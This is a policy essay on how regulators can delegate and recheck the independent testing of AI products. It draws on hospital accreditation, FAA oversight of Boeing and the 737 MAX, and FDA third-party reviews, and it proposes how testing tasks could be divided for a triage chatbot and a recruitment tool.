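Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet federal safety conditions. A state agency can inspect a hospital to check this, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats it as meeting the conditions. In 2021, 82% of Medicare's hospitals used the private route, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

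For years CMS tested the accreditors by repeating some of their inspections. Within 60 days of an accreditor's visit, state inspectors did their own full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. They inspected 99 hospitals this way in the 2019 financial year, and found faults at 48 that were serious enough to limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care or to endanger patients. The accreditor had missed at least one of these serious faults at 42 of the 48. The next year, which the pandemic cut short, accreditors had missed at least one at 18 of the 19 hospitals where state inspectors found serious faults.

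CMS's main measure, the disparity rate, divides the 42 by all 99 inspections, which gives 42%, so it depends partly on how common faults are. The rate for agencies that provide care at home was only 8%, because state inspectors had found serious faults at just 8 of 84 agencies. Accreditors had missed some of those faults at 7 of the 8, the same proportion as for hospitals. A regulator comparing AI testers should therefore look at the proportion of actual failures that each one missed.

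Some of the 42 hospitals may have deteriorated in the 60 days after the accreditor left, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Many of the serious faults concerned buildings, such as fire safety, rather than treatment. CMS didn't report how often two state teams would have disagreed about the same hospital, so it's hard to know how much of the gap came from lenient accreditors and how much from ordinary disagreement between inspectors.

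Meanwhile, CMS was scoring accreditors on measures such as whether they sent letters on time and kept a database up to date. Their average scores ran from 85% to 99%. CMS eventually recognised that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected.

The accreditors also had conflicts of interest. Some sold consulting to hospitals they accredited, often just before an inspection, and some told hospitals the inspection date in advance (CMS, 2026). A rule published in June 2026, which takes effect a year later, restricts this consulting and requires accreditors with poor scores to publish a plan to improve.

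The same rule abolishes the blind repeats. Under CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), government observers will instead accompany accreditors and score how they work. CMS had proposed using both methods, but most of the ten comments it received on this part of the plan opposed the repeats. Commenters argued that a second full inspection burdened hospitals and compared them at two different times.

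Observation can show why an inspector misses things. For example, CMS found that accreditors might accept a hospital's word without checking records. But people tend to work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS found few signs that accreditors sent their best teams to observed visits, but ordinary teams may still have tried harder. CMS would have been wiser to keep a small number of blind repeats. The case for them is even stronger for AI, because a second team can rerun written cases on the same version of a chatbot without disturbing patients.

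### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft makers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing has a unit of such employees. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have to hire them, but they are not independent testers because their employer profits when an aircraft passes.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. Boeing also had test data showing that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume a four-second response, according to Business Jet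 Traveler, but Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

The delegates did not always tell the FAA what they knew. In 2016 one of them raised a concern inside Boeing but not with the FAA. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical staff "at the behest of Boeing".

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the US transport department's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A triage chatbot could raise the same problem if its developer replaced the underlying model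 and called the change a routine update.

Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.
- The FAA must approve each person who joins a manufacturer's certification unit.
- Companies face penalties for interfering with those people's work.
- The FAA can't delegate certain findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

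The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing's delegates could still face retaliation in matters such as pay. Later that year, the inspector general concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective, and made 16 recommendations. One, quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee letter, was to set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before it regained any delegated work.

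By then the FAA had taken back some of the work. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Boeing and the FAA began issuing them in alternate weeks in September 2025, and the FAA returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026 after eight months in which Boeing's findings were comparable to its own (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks is a good way to restore a delegate's powers gradually, and an AI regulator could copy it. But comparing the findings from different weeks gives limited evidence, because Boeing knew whose week it was and the announcement doesn't state how similar the findings had to be. The comparison also concerned how well Boeing built its aircraft, so it would not have revealed a dangerous design like MCAS, which was present in properly built aircraft.

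### Third-party reviews of medical devices

The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, delegates less. Since the late 1990s, makers of eligible low- or moderate-risk devices have been able to pay an accredited outside organisation to review their applications instead of waiting for FDA staff to do so. The reviewer sends the file and a recommendation to the FDA, which still makes the decision and aims to do so within 30 days.

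Under the scheme, companies have typically sent only a few per cent of applications of this kind to outside reviewers. One reason was that the quality of outside reviews was uneven, so the FDA often reviewed the same material again, and a company could pay a reviewer and save little time. In 2017 the FDA committed to improving reviewers' training and accreditation so that it could end routine re-reviews. It is hard to tell from recalls alone whether devices that took this route were less safe, because manufacturers choose which devices to send.

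The FDA's problem is common in delegation. A regulator saves no work by repeating every test, but it is trusting the tester completely if it repeats none.

### What to require of a delegate

Before a regulator delegates anything, it needs written criteria for what counts as a pass and which changes require a new test. The regulator should also decide for itself how risky a product is. Boeing's classification of MCAS reduced the scrutiny it got, and a software company has the same reason to describe its triage chatbot as an information service.

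An accreditor that sells practice inspections has a reason to find little wrong with its customers, even if it declares itself independent. AI testers should not sell advice to companies they assess. Assigning testers to companies at a fixed fee, as in Gujarat, removes another reason to be lenient.

A regulator must be able to withdraw a delegate's status in practice. The FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates because it had inspectors who could do it, and CMS can return a failing hospital to state inspection. Replacing the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, would be much harder. It accredited about five in six privately accredited hospitals in 2021, so withdrawing its approval would leave nearly 3,000 hospitals looking for another inspector. A regulator could limit each tester's market share, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, and could also suspend a tester from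 one kind of work at a time and keep some testing staff of its own.

The regulator also needs the raw results, because a summary could leave out the equivalent of Boeing's ten-second simulator result. For a chatbot, the raw results include every prompt, reply and score, the version tested, and any runs the tester abandoned. The tester's staff should be able to contact the regulator without their manager's permission.

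Finally, someone has to repeat part of the work. Suppose 10% of a tester's assessments are bad, meaning that a competent second team would find a serious failure the tester had missed. If the regulator rechecks 20 assessments chosen at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times. The chance of finding at least one bad assessment is therefore

**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%**

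This assumes that a recheck always exposes a bad assessment. If it does so only half the time, the 10% behaves like 5% in the formula:

| Share of assessments that are bad | Chance that 20 rechecks find at least one | Chance if a recheck exposes only half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 88% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% | 88% |

Rechecking 20 of a tester's assessments is enough to detect a tester who is often wrong, but will usually miss one who is rarely wrong. If one of the 20 is bad, the true share of bad assessments could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the regulator should recheck more. If five are bad, the share is probably about 9% or higher, which seems enough to suspend the tester while someone investigates.

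Rechecks are much more likely to catch a tester who regularly writes bad reports than to catch any particular bad report. If the tester completes 200 assessments a year and the regulator rechecks 20, each report has only a 10% chance of being rechecked. A tester who softens a single report for an important client will probably get away with it, so deliberate falsification should lead to loss of accreditation, even for a first offence. The regulator should choose the 20 at random and investigate complaints separately, because a sample of suspicious cases would exaggerate the tester's error rate.

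### One regulator, a shared unit or a forum

Several regulators may have jurisdiction over the same AI product. In Britain, the MHRA regulates a triage chatbot if it is a medical device. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law for the patient records the chatbot uses. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital, and professional regulators oversee the nurses and doctors.

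A central AI regulator would give companies one place to go and could employ all the scarce testing staff. It would also be responsible for products that no other regulator wants to oversee. But it would know less about asthma than a health regulator and less about lending than a financial one, and it would have to either duplicate those regulators' powers or take them over. Because it would deal with every use of AI, it may also put its effort into whichever use was most recently in the news.

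A second option is to leave each sector's regulator in charge and give them a shared technical unit. The unit would maintain test software, repeat samples of testers' work and lend staff to investigations. For example, it would establish how often an AI system misses an emergency, and the health regulator would decide whether that is acceptable. Ireland chose something close to this in 2025, when it named 15 existing authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act and planned a central office to coordinate them and give them access to experts. The regulators would compete for the unit's time, so a law should specify who sets its priorities.

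The lightest option is a forum such as Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the ICO, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) sets out separately what each regulator expects of companies that test or audit AI, but it provides no common test that would satisfy all four. The CMA has its own data and technology unit, which helps its case teams understand companies' code, and the ICO has sometimes asked for an independent external audit during an investigation.

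A forum like the DRCF is cheap to run and lets regulators notice conflicts before companies do. However, the DRCF can't order a member to act or fill a gap in the law, and neither the MHRA nor the equality regulator belongs to it. The shared unit looks best for AI applications, because the power to stop a product stays with people who understand its use. The unit still needs a rule that names a lead regulator for each kind of product, including kinds that currently have none.

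### Products and the people who use them

British health care shows what can be missed when several regulators share responsibility. In September 2025 the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert advisory body with no statutory powers (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*). Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of these, 73% disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient on safety and performance (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People who answer such calls are more likely than most to want change, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

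In one response, the Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees Britain's health professional regulators, argued that any plan for regulating AI devices has to include regulating professionals. The MHRA can act against a faulty chatbot, and the nursing regulator can act against a careless nurse. But suppose the chatbot rates severe asthma as routine, and a nurse with 30 patients waiting accepts the rating. Each regulator could reasonably conclude that the main fault lay elsewhere. If the problem was that the hospital gave the nurse ten seconds per case, neither regulator could fix it directly.

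Yellow Card, the British scheme for reporting faulty medical devices, already accepts reports about AI. The Professional Standards Authority wants those reports to distinguish, where possible, between a product that performed badly and a user who misunderstood it or lacked training. It also wants no-fault reporting for professionals who used the tool as intended and within their competence. Without this protection, a nurse's report of a bad recommendation could be used as evidence against her.

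Legal responsibility is also uncertain. The Authority cites research by Kit Fotheringham and Helen Smith, who think that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be solely liable in negligence for harm from defective software. If so, clinicians would carry most of the risk even though they have the least power to test the chatbot.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the stages to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A nurse might review every recommendation from a triage chatbot at first, then only a weekly sample once the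 chatbot's results were good enough.

Staged authorisation suits AI well, but it creates a new problem of deciding what counts as research. The Health Research Authority (2026), which oversees research in the health service, has asked for more clarity about when work with AI qualifies. Patients in a first-stage hospital are helping to test a product, so someone has to decide whether they need to give consent and whether an ethics committee should approve the plan. The recommendations are not yet binding. A cross-government response is to follow, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

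### Sharing tests and incident reports

Pooled tests like those EU law allows for banks could save hospitals a lot of money. If 100 hospitals each commission the same test of the same chatbot for $100,000 (the invented figure from earlier), they spend $10 million. If they share one test and each spends $5,000 on checking its own phone numbers, referral rules and staffing, the total is $600,000. The shared test could also be much larger than any single hospital would pay for. But one mistake in it would affect all 100 hospitals, which is a strong reason to have a second team repeat part of it.

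Regulators can also share tests across borders. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan run the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve all five countries. They assess the auditors together, but each decides for itself whether a device can be sold. AI regulators could likewise treat a foreign test of a chatbot as evidence rather than approval, because a chatbot that handles asthma well in Toronto may still give a patient in Leeds the wrong number to call. They should accept the test only for the version and language tested, and only if the raw results come with it.

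Regulators should be quickest to share reports of failures. A useful report would record the product and its exact version, what the patient typed, what the chatbot recommended, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. The MHRA could search these reports for faulty products, the Care Quality Commission for badly run hospitals, and professional regulators for gaps in training. Names should stay out of the shared file unless someone suspects serious misconduct.

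US aviation has a good model for no-fault reporting. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation they reported promptly. A health version should also send reports to a body that can't discipline the people who write them.

### Who should do what for the triage chatbot

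The allocation below covers the eight tasks of independent testing. It is a proposal, and no country currently uses it.

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The health-products regulator, with cases written by a medical college and patients on the panel |
| Choosing the tester | The health-products regulator, by lot from an accredited list |
| Paying | The software company, through a fixed fee to the regulator |
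| Granting access | The software company and the hospital, under a legal duty |
| Running the test | An accredited tester before launch, and the hospital for local checks and weekly monitoring |
| Publishing | The health-products regulator |
| Deciding what follows | The health-products regulator for the chatbot, and the professional regulator for clinicians' conduct |
| Checking the tester | A public testing institute |

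The health-products regulator makes most of the decisions because it can keep the chatbot off the market and has to explain itself to ministers and Parliament. The regulator will have set the pass mark, picked the tester and received the raw results, so it can't simply blame the tester if the chatbot harms someone.

The medical college writes the cases because its members know what severe asthma looks like and which answers are dangerous. It shouldn't set the pass mark alone, because patients also have a stake in the balance between false alarms and missed emergencies.

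An accredited tester runs the main test because neither the regulator nor the college is likely to have enough technical staff, and several testers can take on more work as the number of products grows. The company pays because it profits from the chatbot, but it has no say in which tester is used. The college's specialists should mark the transcripts the tester finds hard to judge.

A public testing institute does the rechecking because a regulator that accredited a tester and approved its reports may not want to discover that the reports were bad. The FAA example also shows that a regulator's managers can find experts inconvenient. The institute should publish its rechecks without needing the regulator's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on security and would need a wider remit and more medical knowledge to do this work. Another public laboratory could do it instead.

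The hospital checks local conditions, such as its opening hours, its referral rules and whether nurses have time to question a recommendation. It also sees patients who come back worse. It should be able to switch the chatbot off without waiting for the regulator, and should have to report when it does.

The professional regulator has the smallest part. It tells nurses and doctors what they must do when they use such a tool, and it investigates those who ignore clear warnings. It has no power over the software company. Asking every nurse to judge whether the chatbot is safe would only give the regulator's job to someone less able to do it.

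### What changes for a recruitment tool

Software that ranks job applicants needs the same eight tasks done, but several of the bodies to do them are missing. Britain has no equivalent of the MHRA to approve hiring software. The ICO enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. The DRCF reports that when the ICO audited organisations that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, it found considerable room for improvement in their data protection compliance and risk management. The audits were voluntary, so companies that expected to do badly could decline.

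There is also no equivalent profession. Human resources staff have a professional body, but people can recruit without joining it and can carry on recruiting if it expels them. Occupational psychologists come closer, because they study how to predict performance at work and their title is legally protected in Britain, but employers don't have to consult them.

| Task | Who should do it for a recruitment tool |
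|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A lead regulator named in law, advised by occupational psychologists, the equality regulator, unions and applicants |
| Choosing the tester | The lead regulator, by lot |
| Paying | The software company, through a fixed fee |
| Granting access | The software company for scores, and employers for hiring decisions and later performance |
| Running the test | An accredited tester, with regular reports of selection rates from employers |
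| Publishing | The lead regulator, in a register that applicants can search |
| Deciding what follows | The lead regulator for the tool, and the equality regulator for unlawful discrimination by employers |
| Checking the tester | A public testing institute, which also sends its own trial applications |

The lead regulator could be the ICO or the equality regulator, as long as the law names one and gives it the power to stop sales. If the law names neither, each may assume that the other will act. The ICO has more experience of examining software, but the equality regulator knows more about discrimination, which is probably the greater danger, and could borrow technical staff from a shared unit.

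Unions and applicants need a larger role than patients have in the triage example, because no profession has a duty to protect the people the hiring software rejects. A nurse who thinks the chatbot is dangerous has a professional obligation to speak up, but a recruiter who suspects that the software rejects too many disabled applicants usually answers only to an employer, who may be satisfied with it.

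Monitoring by the user works less well for the same reason. A hospital may see a wrongly reassured patient again within hours, but an employer seldom learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. The regulator therefore has to require data on everyone the tool scored, not just those who got the job. An employer could occasionally interview a small random sample of applicants the tool had ranked low, without telling the interviewers how the applicants scored. If many of these applicants do well, the tool is rejecting people it should not.

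The public institute can also test a tool without access to its code. It could submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a name or a gap in employment, and count how often the scores differ. An employer can't avoid this test by declaring that a human makes the final decision. The test would reveal some kinds of unfair treatment, but not whether the tool is good at finding people who can do the job.
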